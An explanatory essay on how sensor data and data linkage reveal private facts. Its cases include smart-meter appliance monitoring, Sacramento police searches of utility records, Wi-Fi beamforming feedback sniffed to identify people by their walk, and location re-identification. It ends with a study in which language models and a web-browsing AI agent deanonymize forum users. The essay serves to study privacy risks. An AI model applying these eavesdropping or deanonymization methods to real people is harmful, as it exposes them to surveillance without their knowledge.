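# Big-data inference and the difficulty of foreseeing how new sensing technologies will be used

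## What counts as an unforeseen use

Big-data inference means using large stores of data to draw conclusions about people or places that are not explicitly recorded in the data. Much of the data comes from sensing technologies, which are devices or networks that record physical signals about people or places. Some are ordinary sensors, like the optical pulse reader in a smartwatch. Others record signals while doing a different job, such as electricity meters, which are used for billing, and Wi-Fi routers, which carry internet traffic.

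An inference is a conclusion about a person or place drawn from data that does not state it, such as concluding from a home's electricity meter readings that nobody was there on Tuesday. A secondary use is any use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. An insurer makes secondary use of meter readings, which were collected for billing, when it studies them for signs of poor sleep. Dawn Nafus, an anthropologist at Intel Labs, uses the term "data exhaust" for whatever people can infer from a data set beyond what its creator meant to collect. The Conversation's 2014 article *Detection devices* described a "sensor society" in which firms store sensor data in case it proves useful one day and then mine it automatically, which makes the eventual uses hard to guess.

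This raises the questions of how new uses of such recordings come about and how far anyone can anticipate them. The second question is awkward to state because people mean several different things when they call a use "unforeseen".

### From signal to decision

The household electricity meter is a good example to follow from start to finish, because an engineer worked out early how much could be learned from its readings. In *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (1989), George Hart described a monitor he had invented that fits at the meter socket or on a utility pole down the street and needs nothing inside the house.

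The signal is the voltage and current supplied to the home. When someone switches on an appliance, total power jumps by an amount typical of that appliance, and it drops by the same amount when the appliance goes off. Hart's example is a hair dryer that draws 1,000 watts of real power and 25 units of reactive power, the part that flows back and forth without doing work. Software plots each jump by its real and reactive power and treats each cluster of jumps as one appliance. Timing helps separate appliances that draw similar amounts of power. For example, an electric burner cycles on and off over seconds, while an oven thermostat does so over minutes. In trials in three homes, the prototype reported 75 to 90 percent of the on and off events of the appliances it had identified.

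Conclusions about appliances can lead to conclusions about people. If a water pump, a water heater, a bathroom light and a hair dryer run in the right order, someone is taking a shower. Hart thought one household's plots showed that an occupant routinely showered at noon, but was not quite sure and asked the residents, who confirmed it. Another family had a water bed whose heater ran for shorter periods when blankets covered the bed, so Hart could tell when somebody had made it.

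*Guidelines for Smart Grid Cyber Security* (2010), from the US standards institute NIST, lists the data a utility with smart meters may store: readings at intervals of an hour or less, along with the customer's name, address and payment history.

Someone other than the original collector of data can use it to make a decision about a person years later. For more than a decade, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued the utility and the city, police in Sacramento, California, repeatedly asked the municipal utility, SMUD, to search the records of all 650,000 customers for signs of cannabis growing. Analysts looked for high monthly electricity use and certain patterns in the hourly data, and SMUD sent police more than 33,000 tips. After one tip, sheriff's deputies arrived unannounced at a man's home, accused him of growing cannabis and demanded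 to search the house.

A new use can enter this path at four points.

A new algorithm can create an unforeseen use for an existing sensor. Hart's clustering produced a list of appliances from a billing signal without changing the wiring. Similarly, the optical sensor in Apple's watch measures changes in blood volume through the skin and already supported many other features. Apple (2025) describes an algorithm that examines 30 days of that signal for signs of high blood pressure.

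A second data set can have the same effect. Power readings that describe only a building become information about a customer once they are matched to an account. NIST points out that charging records from electric cars could add the customer's travel times and locations.

The data can also pass to a new owner. Nafus traces how pedometer readings reach social media companies, which are not overseen by a health regulator and have no particular interest in anyone's health. She writes that the social effects of the data change when the participants do.

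Last, somebody can bring a new purpose, and this may require no technical progress at all. The hourly patterns in Sacramento needed smart meters, but a high monthly total is something any old meter could supply; NIST noted in 2010 that police already used consumption figures to look for drug cultivation. Sometimes the purpose comes from a rule that has nothing to do with the sensor. NIST cites the legal scholar Elias Quinn on an Alabama provision under which obese state employees had to pay for health insurance unless they worked at losing weight. Quinn suggested that meter data could show how often a treadmill was running. Nobody designing a meter would have thought to read up on Alabama's employee benefits. (Where the purpose shifts gradually and people contest the shift, the usual name is function creep.)

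### Unanticipated, unintended, undesirable

A consequence is unanticipated if nobody expected it, unintended if nobody aimed at it, and undesirable if it does harm. In everyday speech, people use the first two terms interchangeably. People cannot aim at a result that has never occurred to them, so any consequence they do not anticipate is also unintended. But they often anticipate consequences they do not intend. Clinton Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor does not want the patient to be drowsy but expects it, and so advises against driving.

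Hart's monitor is a similar case to the painkiller. It was intended for research, in which utilities would measure a sample of informed households and average the results. Hart also listed what else people might do with it. Police could watch suspects or political opponents, burglars could time a break-in for when the occupant was out or in the shower, and utilities could sell advertisers the names of households that lacked some appliance. He described how it would spread, from a few homes monitored for research, to many monitored for billing discounts, to all of them. He wrote that the method would "almost certainly be used in many injurious, though unintended, ways", and that publishing it was therefore an act with foreseeable consequences. He still published it, reasoning that the ideas were already in circulation and that the law should make power use as private as a phone call.

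By "unintended consequences", people usually mean harm that came as a surprise. NIST recounts a clear example, though it involves a search engine rather than a sensor. In 2006 AOL released search records with the names removed, and a *New York Times* reporter traced some of them back to individuals. AOL plainly did not want that and seems not to have expected it.

Unforeseen uses can also be welcome. During one of Hart's trials, the monitor detected an underground septic pump drawing abnormally little power, though nobody had set out to inspect the plumbing. The pump and its failure alarm had both broken, and the homeowner didn't know about either.

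Some harmful uses are deliberate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged in January 2025 that General Motors and its OnStar subsidiary had collected precise location and driving-behaviour data from millions of vehicles and sold it without properly telling drivers or getting their consent. A final FTC order in 2026 bars the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The company intended and anticipated the sale of the data, but if the allegations are right, drivers may not have foreseen it.

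Andrews explains that futurists sort consequences into three groups: anticipated and intended, anticipated and unintended, and unanticipated and unintended. Their methods try to move consequences from the third group to the second. This is worth doing, but predicting a harm doesn't prevent it unless someone acts on the warning. Andrews finds that courts, legislatures and agencies mostly wait for evidence of damage before they act, which wastes less effort on dangers that turn out to be trivial.

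### Unforeseen by whom

The General Motors case also shows that calling a use "unforeseen" is incomplete without saying who failed to foresee it, whether the maker, the regulator, the person recorded, or everyone.

Hart, who invented the technique for monitoring electricity use through meters, foresaw in 1989 that police could use it for surveillance. But he reports that almost all the fellow scientists and engineers he asked saw no danger, and that they proposed passwords and encryption. When he pressed them, many accepted that people will abuse any technology but didn't think it was their job to prevent it.

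By 2010, officials knew that household energy data could reveal what people did at home. NIST drew up a table of parties who might want the data. Insurers might adjust premiums for erratic sleep, landlords might check on tenants, creditors might look for signs of a lost job, and police might look for illegal activity. The table also lists lawyers in civil suits, private investigators, the press and burglars. NIST classes most of these uses as secondary, but it classes burglars' use as "illicit" because it is never authorised. A report for the California Energy Commission likewise named police, litigants and criminals among those who could tell from usage patterns whether a home was occupied. The industry knew this too, and NIST quotes Martin Pollock of Siemens Energy, which provides metering services, as saying that the company could infer how many people were in a house, whether they had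 a dog and when they got up that morning.

In December 2011 the IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, quoted Hertzler, a representative of the American utility Xcel Energy, as saying "we do not foresee a need to further mine the data for personal information" (IAPP, 2011). There is no reason to doubt this, but it was a statement about what the utility needed. Customers could not learn from it what a police department might ask for.

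Customers were in the weakest position. Hart thought asking for their consent would not solve the problem, because a typical customer would have no idea how much detail the power line carries.

The Sacramento searches may well have been unforeseen by the households concerned, but they were not unforeseeable. A specialist had described the general possibility in print decades earlier, and NIST had included it in a table. This shows only limited foresight, though, because the table lists nearly everyone who might take an interest in a household, without probabilities, and so would cover almost any later use. Naming a possible use is much easier than predicting which one a particular utility and police force will adopt.

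### The harms at stake

The most basic harm is exposure, when other people learn what someone had kept private. Whether exposure alone counts as a harm is still disputed in law. King (2026), in *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*, describes a case about automated licence plate readers, networked cameras that record every passing car whether or not anyone suspects its driver of anything. A Californian appeal court held that a person suing under the state's plate-reader law must show "actual harm". In September 2026 the two civil-liberties groups asked the state's Supreme Court to take up the case, arguing that mass collection is itself the harm the law exists to prevent. Their reading would let the law apply as soon as a camera records a car, while the appeal court's would require someone to have done something with the record first.

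Unfair treatment is another worry. The FTC noted that the kind of driving data General Motors sold can be used to set insurance rates. EFF found that an analyst in Sacramento had marked one home as suspicious with the note "4k, Asian" ("4k" meant 4,000 kilowatt-hours), and that police sent accusing letters, written only in English and Chinese, to heavy electricity users.

When the new user is a state, it can also coerce people. The deputies threatened to arrest the man they visited after he refused to let them search. A judge later ordered the programme to end, ruling that trawling through whole postcodes with no report of a crime was not an investigation and breached a state privacy statute. The court dismissed the claim that the searches violated California's constitution. Hart had worried that worse governments than Sacramento's might use power signals to find a dissident's printing press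 or an unlicensed photocopier.

The remaining harm comes from decisions based on false inferences. The man had never grown cannabis. He used a lot of electricity because of a spinal injury. SMUD's own analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or simply a large house could produce the same reading. Yet the threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, which is less than the 3,500 one analyst admitted using in one month.

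Mistakes of this kind depend heavily on the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait being looked for. Apple's blood pressure alert is an example. Epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) summarises a validation study in which the watch alerted 41.2 percent of people with undiagnosed high blood pressure and 7.7 percent of people without it. Among adults under 30, about 14 percent have the condition. In a group of 1,000 of these adults, 58 of the 140 with high blood pressure would get an alert, as would 66 of the 860 without it, so 58 of the 124 alerts, or 47 percent, would be correct. Among people aged 60 and over, the base rate is 45 percent, and 81 percent of alerts would be correct. Both results match the figures that Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, reports from a study that applied the watch's error rates to national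 health survey data.

These error rates are tolerable in a watch because the next step is a reading with a blood pressure cuff. They are a bigger problem when the trait is rarer. Suppose one household in 100 had a trait, and someone ran a test with the watch's error rates on 650,000 households, the size of Sacramento's customer base. The test would flag about 2,700 households correctly and about 49,500 wrongly, so about 19 in 20 flagged households would not have the trait.

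## How a signal recorded for one purpose reveals something else

An electricity meter measures something a household does, so it's not surprising that people can learn about the household from it. The inferences drawn from Wi-Fi are less expected. A router and a laptop measure only the quality of the radio link between them, but researchers have used those measurements to tell people apart by how they walk, even people who carry no device.

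### Why a body shows up in a radio signal

Radio waves leave a router in all directions and reach a laptop by many routes. Some go straight there, and others bounce off a wall, a table or a person first. Each object they hit reflects some of their energy and absorbs some. Someone walking across the room blocks some routes and creates others, so the mixture of waves reaching the laptop changes with each step.

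This distortion is a problem for communication because the laptop has to undo it before it can read any data. Each Wi-Fi transmission therefore starts with a predefined pattern called a training field. The receiver compares the pattern it received with the original to measure the distortion. Engineers call this measurement channel state information, or CSI.

Wi-Fi spreads its data over many narrow frequencies, called subcarriers. For each subcarrier, and for each pair of sending and receiving antennas, channel state information (CSI) records how much the wave weakened and how far its peaks and troughs shifted. Each frequency interacts a little differently with the same obstacle, which Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, compare to light in a prism. CSI is therefore far more detailed than signal strength, which is a single number.

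In *Path to Diversity*, a tutorial on Wi-Fi sensing, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that communication engineers treat changes in the channel as faults to correct, while sensing engineers treat the same changes as the information they want. They also explain that Wi-Fi's design makes it a poor sensor. Ordinary channels can resolve distance only to about a metre, and a single link has blind spots for some directions of movement. An analyst gets a long series of numbers that fluctuate when somebody moves, rather than a photograph, and the question is how much a computer can learn from them.

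For years, CSI was also hard to obtain. It stays inside the network card, and extracting it takes modified firmware that exists for only a few chips. Some studies published in 2023 still relied on an Intel card from 2008. Todt and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 6 percent of Wi-Fi devices in use let anyone extract CSI.

### Feedback that anyone nearby can read

Wi-Fi 5, also known as 802.11ac, removed most of that obstacle by accident. It introduced optional beamforming, in which a router with several antennas adjusts the signal from each one so that the waves reinforce each other at the laptop. To do this, the router needs information about how its signal changes on the way. Only the laptop can measure this, so the standard has the laptop send that information back to the router.

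Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security*, set out the steps. The router announces a test and sends a packet that contains training signals and no data. The laptop works out the CSI for each subcarrier k as a matrix H_k, and splits it into three parts:

H_k = U_k S_k V_k†

The columns of V_k describe the directions in which the router should send. The laptop keeps one column for each stream of data, converts those columns into a short list of angles, rounds the angles off and transmits them. This list, called the beamforming feedback information (BFI), is a partial, compressed version of the CSI. Because the router repeats the test regularly, the reports form a running record of the room.

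The laptop sends these reports unencrypted. The designers may have thought a list of antenna angles wasn't worth hiding, and there may have been too little time to encrypt it. In their proposal *TX Capablities of Robust Beamforming*, Apple engineers Kneckt and Sun (2025) explain that in one mode the report must follow the test packet after the shortest gap Wi-Fi allows, which is 16 microseconds at 5 GHz. That may not be long enough for some devices to prepare an encrypted report.

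A listener can pick up BFI reports by switching any ordinary Wi-Fi card to a monitoring mode, without the network's password. An eavesdropper using CSI measures only the path from the router to their own antenna, but every connected laptop and phone broadcasts BFI describing its own path to the router. A single device within range can collect all of these reports, which gives the listener several views of the room.

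### Recognising people by their walk

Todt and colleagues tested how much this feedback reveals about who is walking past. In November 2024 they recorded 197 people, recruited from a student panel in Karlsruhe, on a fixed path through a Wi-Fi field. Each person made 40 normal walks and 20 in each of four other styles: with a backpack, carrying a crate of bottles, through a turnstile, and fast. The team recorded from four positions, one of them in a neighbouring room, and collected all the beamforming reports on one device that had not joined the network. The device collected about ten reports a second, or 40 in a typical walk, each containing 740 numbers.

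The team deliberately kept the analysis crude to see what an attacker with no radio expertise could do. They used a standard recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. The network accepts walks of different lengths, so it could still use a person's speed as a clue. The team rescaled the numbers but did no other signal processing. They trained the network on four-fifths of the normal walks, labelled by walker, and had it identify the walker in the remaining fifth. They did this five times with different splits.

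The network identified the right person 99.5% ± 0.38 of the time, or roughly six mistakes in 1,260 test walks. Technical faults had cut the usable group for beamforming feedback to 161 people, so random guessing would be right about 0.6% of the time. Training on only a fifth of the walks still gave more than 90% accuracy, and using fewer reports made little difference.

A result this good could mean that the network had learned to recognise something other than the walkers, such as the state of the room that afternoon. The team could check this because they had recorded the empty room for 45 seconds before each person came in. Even with two guesses, the network matched an empty room to the person recorded before or after it only 2.34 percent of the time. This is good evidence that it was responding to the walkers, but clothes or shoes may still have helped, since each person's training and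 test walks seem to come from a single visit of up to an hour. The team also asked people not to wear skirts, heels or baggy clothes, and they list performance over longer periods as an open question.

A network trained only on normal walks still recognised people reliably when they carried a crate or hurried. Recognition also worked well at any of the four positions, including the one in the next room, as long as the training and test walks came from the same position. When the team trained on one position and tested on another, accuracy mostly fell below 5 percent, and it passed 25 percent only between the two most similar positions. This makes physical sense, because a body disturbs each radio path differently. *Is your WiFi spying on you?* (Dumé, 2025) reported nearly 100 percent accuracy regardless of the recording angle, but this is true only if the network is trained and tested at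 the same angle. Tracking a person around a city would presumably require labelled recordings of that person at every spot, and might require new ones whenever a router was moved.

Todt and colleagues suggest that those labels could come from the person's own phone. On ordinary days, the phone's hardware address identifies who is walking, and the network can then recognise that person's walk on the day they leave the phone at home to go to a protest. Todt told Dumé that police and criminals have much simpler ways to track people, such as security cameras, but he worries that routers are already everywhere and nobody is suspicious of them.

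Earlier studies had reached similar accuracies with much smaller groups. Todt and colleagues list 24 that identified people from CSI. Half had 14 participants or fewer, and only one had more than 50, reaching 80 percent accuracy with 100 people. Larger groups are harder because each added person is someone else the system could confuse with the others. One early method reported 88.9 percent accuracy with six people but did much worse when the Karlsruhe team ran it on larger groups from their own recordings. BFId is therefore stronger evidence that Wi-Fi can tell apart the staff of an office of 160, and not just the members of a family, at least under laboratory conditions.

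The same feedback also carries information about what people are doing. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing Through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes BeamLens, a system that estimates the angle at which each wave left the router and how long it took relative to the others. From this it works out which reflections came from a body and roughly where. BeamLens recognised activities with 90.16 percent accuracy and located body joints in three dimensions with an average error of 8.64 centimetres. It also drew silhouettes that overlapped the true ones by 70.64 percent, measured as the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover.

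BeamLens is less suited to eavesdropping than BFId because its parts, though ordinary, have to be set up for the purpose. It uses two routers, one with its antennas in a horizontal row and one with them in a vertical row, and the team changed the antenna spacing to sharpen the view. Zhang and colleagues cite other groups that needed less preparation for narrower tasks, such as detecting through a wall whether a room is occupied or inferring a password from the typist's movements.

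### What the sensing standard says about privacy

Todt and colleagues warned that 802.11bf, a standard for Wi-Fi sensing, would arrive "without any privacy protections". The IEEE working group that writes the Wi-Fi standards had published it on 26 September 2025, a few weeks before their paper appeared.

The 802.11bf standard makes sensing an official function of Wi-Fi. *Wi-Fi* (2025), a survey of the technology's first 25 years, explains that the standard fixes the format in which devices report their measurements and leaves the sensing algorithms to manufacturers. *SoK* (2025), a review of Wi-Fi biometrics, predicts that CSI will become readable across different makers' devices. Researchers previously depended on "proprietary hacks" to read it. The hardware obstacle that protected people from CSI-based sensing is therefore likely to shrink as well.

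Describing the standard as "without any" privacy protections was too strong, but the protections it has do not prevent the inference that worried the Karlsruhe team. *Towards Lawful ISAC in Cellular Networks* (2026) lists two protections, randomised device addresses and secure session keys, and notes that the router or the connected device processes the data locally. It finds no rule in the standard on where the results may go next. A random address hides which phone is present, which would make it harder to label walks in the way described above, but it does not disguise a person's body. Session keys keep outsiders, but not the router's owner, from reading protected messages.

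Encryption also offers limited protection here, because someone who cannot read a measurement report can still put up an antenna and measure the radio signal itself. *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* (2022) distinguishes between these two kinds of eavesdropping. A separate privacy amendment, 802.11bi, followed on 23 October 2026. In *11bi D1.0 editorial comments*, its technical editor, Huang (2025), listed encrypted beamforming and CSI reports as one of its features, though under the 2025 drafts both devices had to support it. Millions of older devices will continue to send their reports unencrypted.

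### The recording sets the ceiling

Information theory has a result that describes what all these experiments have in common. Let S be a secret, such as who walked past, let X be a recording, and let f be any analysis of it. Then

I(S; f(X)) ≤ I(S; X)

By the data-processing inequality, no analysis of a recording X can extract more information about a secret S than X holds. This amount is the mutual information I(S; X), which measures how much knowing the recording reduces uncertainty about the secret. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

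Someone who has X can calculate f(X), so being given f(X) as well adds nothing to what they know about S. Someone who has only f(X) cannot know more about S than someone who has both. Therefore f(X) contains at most as much information about S as X does.

The inequality is partly reassuring, because no analysis can recover what the sensor failed to capture. But it also means that any successful analysis proves the information was already in the recording. Picking one person out of 161 equally likely candidates takes about 7.3 bits of information. A network that is right 99.5 percent of the time leaves less than 0.1 bits of uncertainty on average. The beamforming reports in the Karlsruhe experiment must therefore have held at least 7.2 bits about who was walking, whether or not anyone trained a network to extract them.

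As tools improve, analysts can get closer to the limit of what a recording can reveal. The Karlsruhe recordings show this on a small scale. Todt and colleagues also ran their simple network on CSI from 170 people, and it identified 82.4 percent of the walks. LW-WiID, an existing method with signal processing designed for CSI, did better on the same recordings. Any stored sensor data can likewise become more revealing as people invent new tools, for as long as the data exist. Of the 197 Karlsruhe participants, 181 agreed to share their data with other scientists, but the team makes researchers request access instead of publishing the recordings openly, partly because of inferences that are "currently still unknown".

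Devices calculate beamforming feedback from CSI, so by the inequality the feedback can hold no more information about the walker than the CSI it came from. Yet the same simple neural network scored 99.5 percent on the feedback and only 82.4 percent on CSI, the opposite of what Todt and colleagues had expected. One explanation is that the feedback didn't come from the CSI they tested, which they recorded separately on another Wi-Fi network, with 212 numbers per reading against the feedback's 740. Another is that the inequality limits the information in a recording, not how much of it a given neural network can extract. Todt and colleagues suspect that compressing the CSI removes noise and makes the useful part easier to learn. Summarising data before storing it can reduce the most an attacker could learn from it and still make the attack easier.

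It is also risky to assume that a lossy summary has lost the information that matters. Zhang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the step from CSI to feedback is irreversible, but they used their knowledge of radio physics and the Wi-Fi standard to estimate the missing CSI well enough to defeat security systems that rely on it. Their attack succeeded on the first attempt more than 93 percent of the time with single-antenna devices, and within five attempts 73 percent of the time with several antennas.

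The inequality applies only when the analyst works from X alone. If they also have a second source Y, the ceiling becomes I(S; X, Y), which is never lower and can be much higher. The ceiling for X alone can also be low, and it is zero if the secret left no trace in the recording.

### The same pattern in meters and X-rays

George Hart's appliance monitor needed to detect individual jumps in power. Many smart meters store only one reading every half hour, which averages away most of those jumps and limits what can be inferred. In *Revealing household characteristics from smart meter data* (2014), Christian Beckel and colleagues tested how much could still be inferred, using a year and a half of half-hourly readings from 4,232 Irish homes. They trained software to estimate facts about each household's social and economic status, its dwelling and its appliances. For many of these characteristics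 the software was right in more than 70 percent of homes, and for some in more than 80. These figures are weaker than they look, because a program that always answers yes would be right 70 percent of the time about a trait that 70 percent of homes share. Still, the software worked from only half-hourly totals, recorded by meters that nobody had installed to learn about social class.

Medical images contain information about patients' race that the people who use them most did not know was there. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured the probability that, given one patient from a racial group and one from outside it, a network would rank the patient from the group as more likely to belong to it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The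 networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

Radiologists are not known to be able to identify a patient's race from these images. The obvious explanations did not account for the result either, since body-mass index alone gave a score of 0.55, and breast density and the pattern of disease each gave 0.61. The ability persisted when the team filtered out much of the detail in the images or looked at different parts of the body. This makes the information hard to remove before sharing the images, because it isn't confined to one patch that could be blanked out. A hospital that took a chest X-ray to look for pneumonia also stored information about race, which its staff would not have noticed however carefully they read the image by eye.

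### A closed group is not a crowd

The 99.5 percent figure comes from a test in which every walk belonged to one of the 161 people the Karlsruhe network had been trained on, and the network had to choose among them. It had no "none of these" option, so it would have matched even a stranger to one of the 161. Todt and colleagues say that with this type of classifier they could not test how the system handles people outside the training data. The figure is therefore not the chance of finding a wanted person in the street, which is a harder problem.

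When police search a crowd for one person, almost everyone the system scans is someone else. Suppose 10,000 people pass a café, and the system raises an alarm for the target 99.5 percent of the time and a false alarm for 0.5 percent of everyone else. The first rate comes from the closed-group result and is probably too high for this task, which nobody has tested. The second is an assumption, because the study did not measure it.

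The expected number of true alarms is then 0.995, or about one, and the expected number of false alarms is 9,999 × 0.005, or about 50. So about one alarm in 51 is correct, and a given alarm is 98 percent likely to identify the wrong person. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, a fiftieth of the assumed rate.

As with the watch's blood pressure alerts, a second check would make these errors easier to tolerate. An operator might, for example, wait for alarms on two separate days. If the errors were independent and all 10,000 people came back, this would cut the expected false alarms from 50 to 0.25 and still catch the target 99 percent of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a stranger who walks like the target today will probably do so tomorrow.

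## How combining data widens what can be inferred

Combining a recording with a second source of data can support inferences that the recording alone could not. Often the second source is public, but the people who released the recording had never heard of it.

### Joining two harmless lists

Linkage means joining records about the same person from different sources. Suppose researchers publish a sleep study without the participants' names, and a running club posts its race results with each runner's name, postcode, birth year and sex. This table shows four invented rows from the study and the runners who fit them.

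| Postcode | Birth year | Sex | Wakings per night | Runner who fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | 1958 | F | 6 | Ana |
| 4101 | 1983 | M | 1 | Ben? |
| 4101 | 1983 | M | 5 | Ben? |
| 4107 | 1990 | F | 2 | nobody |

A stranger could not learn how Ana sleeps from either list alone. But only one row fits her, so anyone who knows she took part in the study can now tell that she wakes six times a night. Someone who doesn't know she took part has only a good guess, because another woman of her age might live in the same postcode. Ben fits two rows, but a neighbour who knows he has a new baby would probably pick the one with five wakings. The neighbour's knowledge is auxiliary information, which is anything an analyst knows or can obtain from outside the data set they are studying.

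Such details can identify a person when combined. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, full date of birth and sex together single out 87 percent of the US population.

The field that links two data sets can also be one that doesn't seem personal, such as a cab number. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how people recovered poorly disguised cab numbers from a set of New York taxi records. Paparazzi photographs often show a cab's number, so anyone with both the photographs and the records could trace a celebrity's ride. A transport analyst could reasonably have failed to foresee this use of the records.

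Someone who reviews data sets one at a time will miss cases like this, and the number of possible cases grows quickly. With n data sets, each can pair with n − 1 others. That counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For combinations of any size, each data set is either in or out, which gives 2^n selections. Removing the empty selection and the n selections with only one data set leaves

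2^n − n − 1

combinations of two or more. Five data sets give 10 pairs and 26 combinations. Twenty give 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations, while a one-at-a-time review covers 20 cases. A twenty-first data set would add another 1,048,575 combinations.

Most of these combinations are useless, because the data sets have no people in common or no field to join them on. The formula therefore gives the number of combinations a thorough reviewer would have to rule out, which is far larger than the number of real dangers. But it understates the difficulty of the review, because the reviewer would need to know about every other data set, including those that private firms hold and those that do not exist yet.

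### How few points single someone out

Linkage works only if the records differ enough to tell people apart, and location records differ a great deal. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied fifteen months of phone locations from 1.5 million people, accurate to the hour and to the area around an antenna. They took a few points from one person's record, each a place and a time, and counted how many people's records contained all of them. For 95 percent of people, four points were enough to match no record but their own.

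Blurring the data by using larger areas and longer periods reduces uniqueness only slowly. De Montjoye and colleagues found that the share of people who are unique in the data falls as roughly the one-tenth power of the resolution. Making the records ten times coarser therefore multiplies that share by about 10^(−1/10), or 0.79, a reduction of about a fifth.

Being in a larger data set doesn't protect people much either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* measures how uniqueness declines as a data set grows to a million people. The decline slows along the way, so extending the curve in a straight line from its end gives a minimum for larger populations. On that estimate, four location points would still single out at least 73 percent of people in a data set of 20 million, and five points at least 90 percent. Fewer points are enough in a smaller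 data set. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reports that in a Japanese data set of about 100,000 people, one point singled out about 13 percent of them and two points about 97 percent.

To name someone whose record can be singled out in a data set, an attacker must still learn some data points about that person from another source, such as dated photographs or a colleague's memory of a meeting. Tests of how easily people can be singled out take those points from the data set itself, so they match the record perfectly, whereas a half-remembered sighting would not. The tests measure how little outside information an attacker would need, but not how often anyone has it.

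### Why inspecting a release cannot prove it safe

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a privacy standard under which nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not learn without it. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet this standard.

Her example supposes that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can learn little from that fact alone, but with the database they can work out Gross's exact height, even if she is neither Lithuanian nor in the database.

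The general proof rests on what makes a release useful, which is that it answers some question whose answer people could not already predict. Take the simplest case, a single yes-or-no answer that outsiders can guess no better than a coin toss. Let w be 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let y be an unrelated private fact about Ana, 1 if she has a certain illness and 0 if she doesn't. Somebody who knows both passes on only

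z = y ⊕ w

where ⊕ gives 0 if the two digits match and 1 if they differ. On its own, z is no better than a coin toss as a guide to Ana's health, because w is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Once the database reveals w, anyone with z can calculate z ⊕ w, which is y. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad, and here the published statistic serves as the key. In the terms of the data-processing inequality, I(y; z) and I(y; w) are both zero, yet z and w together settle y completely.

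Dwork extended the argument to longer secrets and to any method of cleaning the data, including adding noise, provided the published answers stay close to the true ones. The only releases it does not cover are those that are useless to everybody. Encrypted messages avoid the problem because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas the legitimate user of a public database may also be the attacker.

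Dwork proved that some damaging piece of auxiliary information could always exist, but it may be as contrived as z, and the proof doesn't show how likely anyone is to have it. The theorem does rule out certifying a release as safe against all outside knowledge by examining the release alone. Dwork's alternative, differential privacy, has the more modest aim of limiting how much a person's risk rises because their own record is in the database. She also observed that publishing a cleaned data set once had proved harder than answering questions one by one, possibly because the publisher has to keep the data useful for purposes nobody has specified yet.

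### Learning about people from other people's data

Terry Gross's absence from the database did not protect her, and the same thing happens without contrived hints. In *Predictive privacy*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff describes a model trained on a large group of people who disclosed something sensitive along with ordinary data about what they do. The model learns which patterns in the ordinary data go with the sensitive trait. Somebody then uses it to predict the trait in a person who disclosed only the ordinary data.

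Suppose 10,000 volunteers share their sleep records and say whether they have depression. Ten percent do, but the figure is 40 percent among those with a certain sleep pattern. An insurer who sees the same pattern in a customer's record now has reason to think that customer is four times as likely as average to be depressed, although the customer never mentioned their mood. Removing the volunteers' names would not prevent this inference, which relies only on the link between the sleep pattern and depression. Beckel's study of Irish electricity meters used a similar approach.

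Drawing inferences from combined data undermines the idea that people control their privacy by choosing what to share. In *Get to Know Me*, Pan (2016) imagines a viewer who willingly gives Netflix her film ratings, from which an algorithm infers that she is probably gay, although she never agreed to reveal her sexuality. Mühlhoff argues that people who think they have nothing to hide can also expose others, because their data supplies the examples from which algorithms learn to infer private facts. He points out that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not restrict the use of anonymised data or of the models that companies derive from it.

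Even someone whose own data are missing can be partly predictable from data about the people around them. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* compares how well a person's future locations can be predicted from their own past movements and from other people's movements. Acquaintances' movements could replace up to 94 percent of the predictive information in the person's own past movements. The movements of strangers who visited the same places at about the same times could together replace up to 85 percent.

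These figures are upper limits on predictability, not the accuracy of an actual forecast. The researchers also needed some record of where the person had been to work out which strangers to include. Predictability would therefore be lower than these figures for someone who stays out of every data set, though friends who upload their contacts and calendars make staying out difficult.

### Software that can read ordinary writing

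Older methods of linking datasets needed matching columns, such as a postcode in both tables or ratings of the same films. People also reveal a great deal about themselves in ordinary prose. Extracting that information used to require a person to read the text carefully, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now do it with little human effort.

Lermen and colleagues took the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people and used software to look for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had linked to LinkedIn from their forum accounts, so the researchers could check the matches. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. When they set the software's confidence threshold so that 99 percent of the matches it gave were correct, it found 45.1 percent of the people. An older method, adapted from one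 that had matched Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1 percent.

In another test, an AI agent with web access correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, and 90 percent of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

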